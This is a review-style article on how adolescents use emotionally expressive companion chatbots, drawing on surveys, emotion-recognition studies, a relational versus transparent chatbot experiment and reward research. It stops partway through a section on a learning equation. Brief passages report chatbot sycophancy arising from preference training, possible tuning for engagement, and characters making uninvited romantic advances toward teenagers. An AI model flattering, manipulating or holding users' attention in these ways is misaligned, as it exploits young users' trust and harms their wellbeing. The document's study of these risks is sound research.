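# Adolescent development and the design of emotionally expressive AI companions

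## What companion chatbots are and how teenagers use them

A companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika, which gives each user a single artificial friend, and Character.AI, which hosts more than ten million characters written by its users. Many people also find company in a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they may have opened to do their homework. These systems speak as if they had feelings, remember what the user has told them, and answer at any hour. Psychologists have reason to ask whether this affects adolescents differently from adults, because adolescents are still learning to read other people's emotions, react strongly to approval, and care a great deal about what their peers think of them.

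### The parts of a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of an enormous body of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. The model has no fixed character of its own, so it is given a persona prompt, a set of instructions that describes a character and how that character talks. The prompt is usually hidden from the person chatting, but on Character.AI users write it themselves. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of the site's young users, explains that users fill in a name, a description, a definition and a greeting. The model then generates everything else the character says.

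A chatbot's model works only from the text it is given, which has a maximum length (the context window), so the early parts of a long conversation eventually drop out. To help the chatbot remember, developers save facts about the user and add them to later prompts, which is how it can ask on Friday about an exam the user mentioned on Monday. This method is imperfect, and young Character.AI users complained that characters forgot the plot and that a character in a wheelchair would get up and walk. One user worked around this by writing a character's traits into the dialogue as a journal entry.

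Speech synthesis and animation can give a chatbot a voice and a moving face. Character.AI's version, AvatarFX, lets children talk with characters before they can type. Notifications bring people back to the app, and Blake and colleagues also describe new characters emailing users to draw them further into the character library.

After a model has learned from text, developers show people pairs of replies to the same message, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Some also use ratings from ordinary users. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so this training can push a model towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users regardless of merit. It is less clear whether companies also tune their chatbots to hold attention. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues that they have a motive to, since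 social media and video services already treat likes and watch time as proxies for value. This is an argument from analogy and does not show how any particular company trained its chatbot.

### Companion by design and companion by use

Chatbots that companies do not sell as companions can also have all of these parts. ChatGPT has memory, a voice and training on human preferences, and most teenagers use it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey reported by Neugnot-Cerioli, 59% of US teenagers used ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Google's Gemini and 20% for Meta AI. A teenager may start with an essay question and go on to describe a quarrel with a friend, using the same chatbot for a different purpose.

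California's Senate Bill 243 of 2025 defines a companion chatbot by function, as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive and human-like responses, and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes bots that only do customer service or similar business tasks, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-command speakers. A narrower alternative is to define companion chatbots as a product category, made up of apps such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI that people seek out for their characters. That category is easier to police, but it depends on how a company describes itself, and Character.AI describes itself as an entertainment company.

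Nearly every capable assistant can meet a social need if a user turns to it for that, so the number of people who use a "companion chatbot" under California's functional definition is a poor estimate of how many use one for companionship. To find that out, researchers have to ask people what they use the chatbot for.

### Adolescence and its stages

The World Health Organization defines adolescence as the years from 10 to 19. Clinicians commonly divide it into three stages, though the exact ages vary slightly. Early adolescence, from about 10 to 13, brings puberty and a growing interest in friends, while thinking is often still fairly concrete. In middle adolescence, from about 14 to 17, romantic interest, worry about status and the push for independence from parents all grow. In late adolescence, from 18 into the early twenties, identity and plans become firmer and self-control approaches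 its adult level. Neugnot-Cerioli prefers a range of 13 to 18 because most platforms admit users at 13 and special legal protections end at 18. Most surveys and laws use "teenager" for ages 13 to 17.

An 11-year-old and a 17-year-old bring different abilities to the same chatbot and use it differently. In the US, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Older users are also more likely to discuss their feelings or personal problems with AI. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 48% of AI users aged 16 and 17 had done so, compared with 29% of those aged 9 to 12.

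### How many use chatbots for company

Estimates of the share of young people who turn to a chatbot for company or support range from 5% to 72%, depending on the question. The best-known figure, 72%, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), for which Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children's media use, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. Respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", as quoted in Axios's *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The definition included ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude if a teenager used them as companions, but excluded homework helpers. When then asked "How often do you interact with AI companions?", 72% said they had done so at least once and 52% said they did so a few times a month or more.

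The 72% figure is best read as an upper limit. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots despite the definition, although he still thought the true number was large. The definition also covered role-play with a character from a favourite show, so the figure includes teenagers who tried that once for fun.

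In a March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 how often they used AI for various purposes, including "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Of the 86% who used AI, 37% had done this at some time (roughly a third of all the children surveyed) and 5% did it daily. Asked whom they would talk to first about such problems, 56% of the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. The survey may understate how many children confide in chatbots. SSRS, which describes the fieldwork in *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), invited the children through their parents, and a child who secretly confides in a chatbot might not admit it in a survey that arrived that way.

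Other pollsters have worded their questions differently. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital distinguished between using AI to look up information, to get advice and as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). *Исследование* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, gives the exact sample size. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, asked whether chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Ipsos BVA, polling for France's privacy regulator, asked about discussing intimate or personal matters, as Reuters reported in *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. Pew has asked both teenagers and adults about emotional support. In its February 2026 report on how teenagers use and view AI, about 12% of US teenagers said they had got emotional support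 or advice from chatbots. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives Pew's figures for adults, which come from a separate survey.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 1,060 in the US, aged 13–17 | Ever interacted with an "AI companion" | 72% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | 1,211 in the US, aged 9–17 | Ever used an AI chatbot or companion in free time | 65% (teenagers: 77%) |
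| Ipsos BVA, via Reuters, early 2026 | 3,800 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, aged 11–25 | Discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot | Nearly half |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 in the US, aged 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| Internet Matters, via Neugnot-Cerioli, 2025 | 1,000 in the UK, aged 9–17 | Chatting with a chatbot feels like talking to a friend | 35% |
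| Gallup, via Gault, November 2026 | 15,925 in 16 countries, aged 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% (for advice: 68%) |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults aged 18–29 | Get emotional support from chatbots | About 20% |

The October 2026 figure is near the top because the question combined "chatbot" and "companion", so it mostly measures chatbot use of any kind. Five of the eight years in Gallup's age range are adult years, and the Ipsos BVA sample includes people up to 25, so neither result is strictly about teenagers. Use also varies by country. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, a survey of nearly 2,850 adolescents, found that 46% of Brazilian teenagers used chatbots daily, compared with 20% of French teenagers. Pollsters also differ on daily use. The Lab's figure for American teenagers was 36%, whereas Common Sense Media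 found that 29% used AI of any sort every day. Overall, the surveys suggest that about a third of young people in the countries covered have used a chatbot for company or to talk over something personal, although Pew's figure for US teenagers is lower, at 12%. A much smaller group seems to rely on one.

Teenagers who use AI are not necessarily devoted to it. Only 11% of the teenage users in the October survey said they enjoyed AI "a lot". When Gallup asked young people to rate their AI companionship, the most common answer in most countries was "medium". Among those with AI friends, almost half of Australians but only 12% of Poles rated theirs highly.

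### What young users say they get from it

Blake and colleagues give the closest look at teenagers' motives. They spent eight months observing Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord, where fans of the site talk to one another. They analysed 4,172 self-introductions, then sorted 148 posts by users under 18 into themes. Half of the introductions gave an age between 13 and 17, and a third gave no age. Among the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character.

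Much of what the teenagers described was play. They used a single "character" to play a whole cast, such as a troupe of unhinged travelling actors or a summer camp, and wrote the scenes together with the model. One had developed a plot that ran to three books. Others rotated through characters from whatever show they were watching, which is hard to reconcile with the image of a lonely teenager attached to one artificial partner. Some liked to insult the bots or act out kidnappings and shootings, and complained when a villain suddenly began to behave morally.

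Comfort was the other large theme. Users made "comfort bots" for breakups, period pain, exam nerves or moving house, often based on a fictional character they already loved. One wrote that a character had comforted them and told them to talk to a friend at school. Some sought out sad stories to cry or work off anger. Blake and colleagues sort these uses into restoration (settling one's feelings), exploration (creative experiment) and transformation (working out who one is), and the same teenager may move between them from day to day.

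Users mentioned romance in the posts mainly to complain about it. Some built characters around a crush or a favourite game hero, but many more of the quoted posts describe characters that made uninvited advances, including a foster father who kept trying to touch a 16-year-old character and siblings who insisted on a love story. Several young users wanted the bots to ask for consent first. The posts cannot show how common romantic role-play is, since teenagers may well avoid posting on a public server about romances they enjoy.

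That limit applies to the whole study. Its subjects were unusually keen users who chose to post in front of their peers. They reported their own ages and wrote before November 2025, when Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s. Blake and colleagues use the material to argue that adults misread dark play as distress. The point is fair, but play and need are not always separable. Blake and colleagues note that the teenager at the centre of a 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI began with fantasy role-play that later extended into deeply personal matters.

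Other young people describe chatbots more as a relief from judgement. Lee, a researcher whose Rithm Project surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24, told The 74 that young people feel they lack permission to be their "real, unfiltered selves" and so turn to a machine that affirms them. The European figures from the Ipsos BVA survey partly support this. While 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist, more found it easy with friends (68%) and parents (61%).

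### What different kinds of study can show

Surveys like these can show how common a behaviour is and what goes along with it, but not what causes it. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, and its researchers cautioned that lonely people may seek out chatbots, that chatbots may alter people's social lives, or that something else may explain both. A randomized trial can separate these possibilities. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to, say, a chatbot that talks affectionately or one that talks plainly, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. A later difference too large to be explained by chance is then an effect of the chatbot. However, trials are usually short, and ethical limits on experimenting with minors mean that the volunteers are often adults, whose reactions may not match those of a 13-year-old. In a simulated-user test, researchers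 pose as a teenager, or program another model to do so, send the chatbot prepared messages and grade the replies. Because no young person takes part, the test can show that a chatbot will give dangerous advice under certain conditions, but not how often real teenagers create those conditions or what they do afterwards. Developmental science supplies indirect evidence. Laboratory studies of how adolescents respond to human faces, money or the approval of peers give grounds for predicting how they will respond to a chatbot, but these predictions remain inferences until someone tests them with teenagers and chatbots.

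## How teenagers read emotion in a machine's words, voice and face

A chatbot can express emotion through an affectionate sentence, a warm tone of voice or a smile on an animated face. The teenager recognises the emotion, may infer a mind behind it, and may then trust the chatbot and feel close to it. For decades, psychologists have studied how people recognise emotion in human faces and voices, but they have only recently begun to study the later steps with chatbots.

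Developers add some of the cues on purpose. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, lists names, human voices, emojis and the "typing" icon used in private messaging. Other cues appear unplanned, because language models learn from text in which people write a great deal about their feelings. Older voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa had only the personality their designers wrote by hand. With a language model, developers who want less emotional language have to train or instruct the model to avoid it.

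### Recognising emotion in faces

Ten-year-olds recognise most facial expressions about as well as 16-year-olds do, but they are much worse at fear and disgust. Lawrence, Campbell and Skuse (2015), in *Age, gender, and puberty influence the development of facial emotion recognition*, tested 478 London schoolchildren aged 6 to 16 with 60 photographs of adult faces, ten for each of six emotions. The children looked at one face at a time and clicked on the word that best described the person's feeling. Combining the results for boys and girls gives these shares of correct answers:

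| Emotion in the face | Age 10 | Age 13 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Surprise | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Sadness | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Anger | 73% | 74% | 78% |
| Disgust | 53% | 66% | 80% |
| Fear | 51% | 59% | 76% |

Children can stop improving at recognising an emotion while they still make mistakes. The 16-year-olds misnamed a quarter of the sad faces, and the 6-year-olds did no worse. The percentages depend heavily on the pictures and the task. In *Recognition of Facial Emotional Expressions Among Italian Pre-adolescents, and Their Affective Reactions*, children aged 11 to 14 scored over 85% on every basic emotion, whereas London children of those ages recognised about 60% of the fearful faces.

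Puberty may matter as well as age, though the evidence conflicts. Among 173 of the older London pupils, those in advanced puberty recognised anger and disgust better than those in mid-puberty, even after Lawrence and colleagues allowed for age, sex and IQ. The researchers suggest that adolescents become more alert to signs of disapproval as they mature. However, *Adolescent Basic Facial Emotion Recognition Is Not Influenced by Puberty* reports that accuracy stayed stable across adolescence and only speed improved.

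### Recognising emotion in voices

The ability to recognize emotion in voices takes longer to develop. In *Categorical emotion recognition from voice improves during childhood and adolescence*, Grosbras, Ross and Belin (2018) played short wordless sounds, such as laughs, sobs and screams, to 225 people aged 5 to 17 and to 30 adults. Listeners chose one of four emotions for each sound, so guessing would have averaged 25% correct.

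| Emotion in the voice | Age 9–11 | Age 12–14 | Age 15–17 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Sadness | 86% | 85% | 86% | 93% |
| Fear | 86% | 89% | 96% | 82% |
| Anger | 53% | 67% | 66% | 74% |
| All four | 80% | 84% | 87% | 87% |

Average accuracy reached the adult level between ages 14 and 15. Anger remained the hardest emotion to recognize, and the oldest adolescents mistook 18% of the angry sounds for sadness. They recognized fear better than adults did, but this may be due to chance because few adults took part.

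Teenagers find tone of voice in ordinary speech harder still to read. Morningstar, Ly and colleagues (2018), in *Mid-Adolescents’ and Adults’ Recognition of Vocal Cues of Emotion and Social Intent*, asked actors to speak neutral sentences in seven tones, including friendliness and meanness as well as the basic emotions. They played the recordings to 50 adolescents aged 13 to 15 and 86 adults. When the speaker was an adult, the adolescents recognised 79% of the angry recordings and the adult listeners 83%. The scores were 64% and 72% for sadness, 55% and 64% for friendliness, and 51% and 58% for fear. After a correction for listeners who overuse certain answers, the adolescents were reliably worse than the adults only at recognising fear and sadness.

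When the speakers were themselves aged 10 to 15, both groups of listeners did worse overall, and the adolescents also fell behind on anger (47% against 62%) and friendliness (46% against 57%). Young speakers change their pitch less from one emotion to another, which makes the emotions harder to tell apart. *Age-related differences in neural activation and functional connectivity* (Morningstar, Mattson and colleagues, 2019) found a similar difficulty in 41 listeners aged 8 to 19, who recognised only 40% of the emotions in 13-year-olds' voices when choosing from five options. Older listeners did better and showed more activity in frontal brain areas while judging the voices.

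Younger adolescents compensate for difficulty reading tone of voice by relying on the situation. Aguert, Laval and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring Emotions from Speech Prosody*, asked 60 children aged 5 to 13 to judge whether a speaker was happy or sad when only the tone of voice indicated this. Even the 13-year-olds had not fully mastered the task, and the children drew on the context although it contained no emotional information. Filippa, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional prosody recognition enhances and progressively complexifies from childhood to adolescence*, had 133 young people aged 6 to 17 rate emotions in meaningless speech on sliding scales. Their judgements became more accurate and more complex with age.

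Overall, adolescents can recognise happiness in a face or a voice, and sadness and anger in a face, about as well at 10 as they will at 16. The ability to recognise fear and disgust in faces, anger in wordless sounds, and fear and sadness in speech develops later. So does the ability to recognise friendliness, the tone a companion chatbot uses most, in young speakers, but adolescents recognise it in adult speakers about as well as adults do.

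### Why a synthetic cue is different

Teenagers have trouble reading emotion in human voices, but they may still read a chatbot's correctly. When a chatbot writes "I care", the emotion is stated, so a teenager doesn't have to infer it. Designers can also make a synthetic voice or an animated face easier to read than a classmate's. Recognizing emotion is not all that matters in a conversation, but in that respect a chatbot should be one of the easier partners a teenager talks to.

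The recognition tests don't measure whether a listener can tell a felt emotion from a performed one, which is the important judgement with a chatbot. In the 2018 study by Morningstar and colleagues, the speakers were acting, and raters had chosen the recordings that sounded most recognisable and authentic. A listener was right if they named the emotion the actor was portraying, whatever the actor felt. A 15-year-old could therefore score as well as an adult without being able to make that distinction.

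Human emotional cues can be unclear and inconsistent, but they carry information about what a person feels and will do next. A teenager who thinks a friend sounds annoyed can watch how the friend behaves and correct the guess if it was wrong. Teenagers also find out that someone who promises always to be there is sometimes busy or bored. A chatbot expresses warmth more clearly and consistently, but it doesn't feel any. Its next message will probably be just as warm, so continuing the conversation does not help a teenager discover that the chatbot doesn't care about them.

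This argument is an inference from how people learn, since none of the recognition studies above used a synthetic voice or face. *The development of cross-cultural recognition of vocal emotion during childhood and adolescence* supports one part of it. The study found that recognising emotion in voices depends on social experience as well as maturation, and it suggests that adolescence may be a good time to learn the skill. It does not follow that hours with a chatbot weaken the skill. A chatbot's clear examples of emotion might even help a teenager who struggles to recognise emotion in other people's voices.

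### Inferring a mind behind the words

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Akbulut and colleagues draw on an influential 2007 account by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, which holds that people anthropomorphise for three reasons. They reason about unfamiliar things from what they know best, which is other people, they want to explain and predict what things around them will do, and they want company. If people anthropomorphise because they want company, lonely people should do it more. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had been thinking about their loneliness judged a vaguely human robot to be more human-like.

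Much of this happens without deliberate thought. In experiments from 1994 that Akbulut and colleagues also describe, people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them while knowing that they were machines. A teenager can likewise know that a chatbot has no feelings and still feel comforted when it says it cares. Questionnaires often don't separate what people feel from what they believe. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that 35% of British children said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among vulnerable children, meaning those with special educational needs or a condition that requires professional help. A child could give that answer without believing that the chatbot was a friend.

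The evidence is mixed on whether anthropomorphism fades steadily with age. The children in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), few of whom had used a chatbot before, gave it average ratings above 4 out of 5 for its ability to perceive and to know things, but they rated a parent higher on those abilities and on feeling and imagination. Some earlier studies found that younger adolescents anthropomorphise chatbots more than older ones. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, found no link between age and anthropomorphism among 11- to 15-year-olds. Younger participants trusted an affectionate chatbot slightly more, but the correlation was weak (−0.15). The five-year age range may be too narrow to reveal a gradual change.

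AI literacy, an understanding of what these systems are and how they work, may not protect teenagers as much as expected, because it covers several beliefs that need not change together. *Almighty ChatGPT?* (Jaggy, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) starts from research suggesting that pupils may think generative AI knows everything. A pupil could drop that belief after catching a few factual mistakes and still feel that the chatbot was fond of them. The Raspberry Pi Foundation (2025), which promotes computing education, advises teachers to say "an AI system" or "a model" instead of "an AI", so that pupils do not picture a person. This may correct a pupil's explanation of how a chatbot works, but the experiments with computers give reason to doubt that it would also change how the pupil reacts during an emotional conversation.

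### The experiment with two chatbot styles

Kim and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's conversational style changes how adolescents see it. They compared a relational style, in which the chatbot expresses feelings in the first person, shows affection and promises commitment, with a transparent style, in which it is kind but informational and says plainly that AI has no feelings. They registered the study publicly in July 2025. Registering a plan in advance makes it harder to choose hypotheses after seeing the results.

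The participants were 284 parent-adolescent pairs in the United States. Parents joined through an online research platform and passed a survey link to their child. The adolescents were 11 to 15 years old, with an average age of 13, and half were boys. Of the adolescents, 94% had used an AI chatbot and 58% a companion app.

Every participant read two conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. The researchers generated both with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the two were almost the same length (175 and 179 words). In each, classmates have ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and by the end the student decides to speak to them about it. The relational chatbot says that it hates what happened, calls the student "super brave" and promises, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The transparent chatbot says, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows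 being ignored can be upsetting." It then describes what many students feel and mentions research on teamwork.

After each conversation, the adolescents rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. The score for how human it seemed was the average of five scales, such as "machine-like" to "human-like" and "not aware" to "aware". Trust, closeness and helpfulness each had a single scale.

| Average rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
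|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Like a human | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The relational style therefore made the chatbot seem closer and more human, but had a smaller effect on trust. Because the same adolescents rated both versions, differences between people cannot explain the gaps between the ratings. A high score for human-likeness mostly means that the text sounded like a person. One of the score's five scales ran from "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly", and only the scale about awareness comes close to measuring whether adolescents thought the chatbot had a mind.

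The experiment also cannot isolate which part of the relational style made the difference. The relational chatbot praised the student more, the transparent one gave more specific advice, and the transparent conversation had one more exchange. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that warmth or apparent sophistication may have contributed. Because the result applies to all these features combined, it does not show that a sentence denying feelings would by itself make a chatbot seem less close.

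### Were the two styles equally helpful?

On average, adolescents rated the relational chatbot 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88. This gap is bigger than the one for trust, which Kim and colleagues do count as a real difference. That casts doubt on their conclusion that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, which they take as a sign that a transparent chatbot can stay useful while seeming less human.

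The conclusion depends on a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. For helpfulness, the estimate was 8.2%, above the usual cut-off of 5%. But a result above the cut-off does not show that there is no difference, especially when the averages differ visibly. In further analyses, Kim and colleagues adjusted for one more characteristic of the adolescents at a time, such as use of companion apps or a diagnosis of anxiety. The helpfulness gap was statistically significant in four of these seven analyses.

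The statistical model may explain the inconsistency. Adjusting for age in this kind of comparison can produce an estimate of the gap at age zero, unless the researcher first centres the ages on their average. The human-likeness results suggest a problem of this sort. The test statistic for that difference, which measures how clearly it stands out from random variation, rose from about 5 in the main analysis to about 103 after adjustment for companion-app use, although the ratings were the same.

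Adolescents seem to have found both chatbots helpful, and the relational one somewhat more so. Switching to a transparent style would probably make a chatbot seem slightly less helpful. The experiment does not show whether its advice would actually help less, since no participant had to use it.

### What adolescents and parents preferred

When asked which chatbot they would talk to in real life, 67% of adolescents picked the relational one, 14% picked the transparent one, and 19% found both equally good. Parents were more cautious when choosing for their child, with 53% picking the relational chatbot and 29% the transparent one. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither, and counting all adolescents lowers the share who picked the relational chatbot to about 60%.

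The gap between the generations may partly reflect the wording of the question. The adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", while the parents' answer sheet described the options as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the honest "helper" chatbot. The word "honest" could have steered some parents towards the transparent style. Even so, just over half of parents preferred the relational style for their child.

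Parents of adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot described poorer family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent one, and the adolescents themselves reported more stress and anxiety. They also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both chatbots equally, though not reliably poorer than those who preferred the transparent one. The evidence for a difference in social isolation was weak, and there was no significant difference in depression. Boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did on every measure.

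Kim and colleagues found that most adolescents preferred the relational chatbot to the transparent one. They describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but the anxiety scores suggest that those who preferred it were typical and those who turned it down were calmer than average. They used scales on which the average young person scores 50 and about two thirds score between 40 and 60. The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 51 for anxiety, while the 35 or so who chose the transparent one averaged 45. For family relationships, the averages were 47 and 52 respectively.

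Adolescents with difficult relationships may be looking for warmth in a chatbot, which psychologists call social compensation. But another factor, such as how their family talks about technology, may influence both their relationships and what they prefer in a chatbot.

### From feeling closer to being harmed

The experiment measured first impressions, not harm. The adolescents read a stranger's conversation about one everyday problem, in a survey that took about 15 minutes. They did not chat with either bot, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone used chatbots more, confided less in friends or felt worse. Inferring harm from these ratings requires assuming that the closeness would also arise in real conversations and would change what teenagers do in ways that are bad for them.

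The assumption about real conversations has some support. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people who used a relational chatbot for a week felt a stronger bond with it than people who used a less relational one. Some evidence also suggests that attachment affects behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues describe users who had grown fond of a voice assistant and were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. They argue that people attached to a chatbot may reveal more private information, rely on it too much and be easier to manipulate. These risks are plausible, but Akbulut and colleagues did not measure them in teenagers.

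Whether closeness is harmful depends partly on what the chatbot says. Both chatbots in the experiment encouraged the student to talk to classmates, and a teenager who felt close to one of them might have been more willing to do so. Closeness would be dangerous if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or told the teenager to keep secrets from their parents. Even good advice could do harm over time if a teenager came to depend on it and stopped asking other people.

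The ratings are therefore a good reason to look for harm, particularly since most adolescents preferred the style that felt closest. But they do not show how common or serious any harm is. Measuring that requires studies of what people do over weeks of real use. Researchers have begun to run some, including trials of expressive voices and of reminders that a chatbot is not human.

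## How approval and constant replies act on a teenager's sensitivity to reward

Most adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the affectionate chatbot, which also praised the student more than the plain one did. Praise is a social reward, and a companion chatbot can supply it within seconds at any hour. If adolescents respond to rewards more strongly than adults, as many psychologists believe, they may also find such a chatbot harder to stop using. The evidence for a stronger response comes mostly from experiments with money and with "likes" on social media. Teenagers have also described overusing chatbots, but their accounts don't establish what drives the behaviour.

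### The dual-systems account

The dual-systems account, also called the imbalance account, attributes adolescent behaviour to parts of the brain maturing at different speeds. Regions deep in the brain that respond to reward and emotion develop early, while the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back an impulse or stick to a plan, keeps developing into the twenties. Both systems are immature in children and mature in adults, but in adolescents the reward system is ahead. Supporters use this gap to explain why teenagers take risks that they understand, particularly when friends are watching. The gap might also explain why a teenager with an exam in the morning is still messaging a chatbot at 1 a.m.

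Weak self-control could produce that behaviour without any unusual response to reward. To study the response itself, researchers scan people's brains while giving them rewards. They look especially at the nucleus accumbens, a small region that becomes more active when people expect or receive something they want.

Silverman and colleagues (2015) pooled 26 brain-scanning studies in a meta-analysis. According to *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, they found that adolescents and adults used a similar reward network, but several of its regions were more likely to be active in adolescents. The method calculates where the brain coordinates reported by the studies cluster. It therefore measures how consistently researchers find activity in a region and gives little information about how strong that activity is.

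Individual studies disagree. Bjork, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Adolescents, Adults and Rewards*, scanned 24 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 24 adults aged 22 to 42 during a task in which they could win money. The adolescents' nucleus accumbens responded less than the adults' to cues signaling a possible reward. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks, which differ in whether they measure responses to expecting a reward or receiving one, and in how likely the reward is. Small samples are another problem, because a few unusual people in a group of two dozen can shift the average.

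*Mapping adolescent reward anticipation, receipt, and prediction error* (2018) used a much larger sample of 1,510 adolescents. It identified brain regions that responded reliably when participants expected a reward, received one or got an unexpected result. This is good evidence that adolescent brains track rewards closely, but because the sample included only adolescents, it cannot show whether their brains do so more strongly than adults' brains.

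Teenagers also differ widely from one another in ways that averages don't show. *Neural Reactivity to Social Reward* draws on a theory that some adolescents' brains make them more susceptible to both good and bad social surroundings. If the theory is right, the teenagers most harmed by a manipulative chatbot might also benefit most from a good one.

### What likes do to teenagers

Among well-studied forms of approval, likes are the most similar to a chatbot's praise. Sherman, Payton and Hernandez (2016), in *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, built an imitation of Instagram that teenagers could use inside a brain scanner. They recruited 34 people aged 13 to 18, asked them for photos from their own accounts, and told them that about 50 other adolescents had already seen the study's photos. Each participant then viewed 148 photos for three seconds each and pressed a button to like each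 photo or move on.

The researchers had made up the number of likes under every photo. They randomly gave half of each teenager's own photos 23 to 45 likes and the other half 22 or fewer, with similar subject matter in each half. In the 32 participants with usable scans, the nucleus accumbens was more active when they saw their own photos with many likes than when they saw those with few. Likes on other people's ordinary photos had a weaker effect, and likes on photos of risky behaviour, such as smoking marijuana, had no detectable effect in that region. The teenagers were also more likely to like a photo if it already seemed popular.

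The experiment had no adult group, so it cannot show that teenagers find likes more rewarding than adults do. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* describes a follow-up in which 26 university students, aged about 20 on average, went through the same procedure. Their nucleus accumbens responded similarly to likes on their own photos. This comparison did not reveal a steep decline in sensitivity after adolescence.

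*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison between teenagers and older adults. The researchers analysed about 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 users with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 users with estimated ages of 30 to 39. Their model assumes that people post again sooner when a post gets more likes than usual and wait longer when it gets fewer. For each user, they estimated a learning rate, which measures how strongly likes change the person's pace of posting. They adapted the model from *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, which could not compare age groups because its data did not include users' ages.

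The average learning rate was 44% higher in teenagers than in adults, but rates varied so much within each group that the effect is very small (d = 0.08, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation). If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen teenager would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

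The estimates for individual users are also unreliable. When the researchers simulated users with known learning rates, the correlation between the true rates and the model's estimates was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. The model did detect the difference they had built into the two simulated groups, so it can be used to compare thousands of teenagers with thousands of adults, but it would be a poor way to identify which teenagers are especially sensitive. The real groups also differed in how many likes they received, an average of 208 per post for teenagers and 97 for adults, and the adults' followers may have been less representative of the people they cared about.

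da Silva Pinho and colleagues also ran an experiment with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40. For 14 minutes, participants browsed a feed and posted memes, choosing each one from a set of six. Forty people had rated the memes beforehand. In the first half, the researchers offered memes with 28 to 34 likes, and in the second half memes with 6 to 18. When the likes dropped, mood fell by an average of 6.0 points on a 100-point scale in the younger group and by 2.7 points in the adults. Everyone saw the popular memes first, so some of the fall may reflect boredom with the task, although boredom would explain the gap between the groups only if the younger participants tired of it faster. The drop in likes did not change their posting speed any more than it changed the adults'.

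The studies give fair evidence that likes are rewarding to teenagers and some evidence that teenagers react to them slightly more than adults do. They do not support the idea that teenagers are powerless to resist approval, nor do they show that praise from a chatbot has the same effect as approval from other people. Teenagers learn something about their standing among their peers from a like, whereas a chatbot's compliment is private and takes no effort to produce.

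### The learning rule

Psychologists often describe learning from reward with a short equation:

V ← V + α(R − V)

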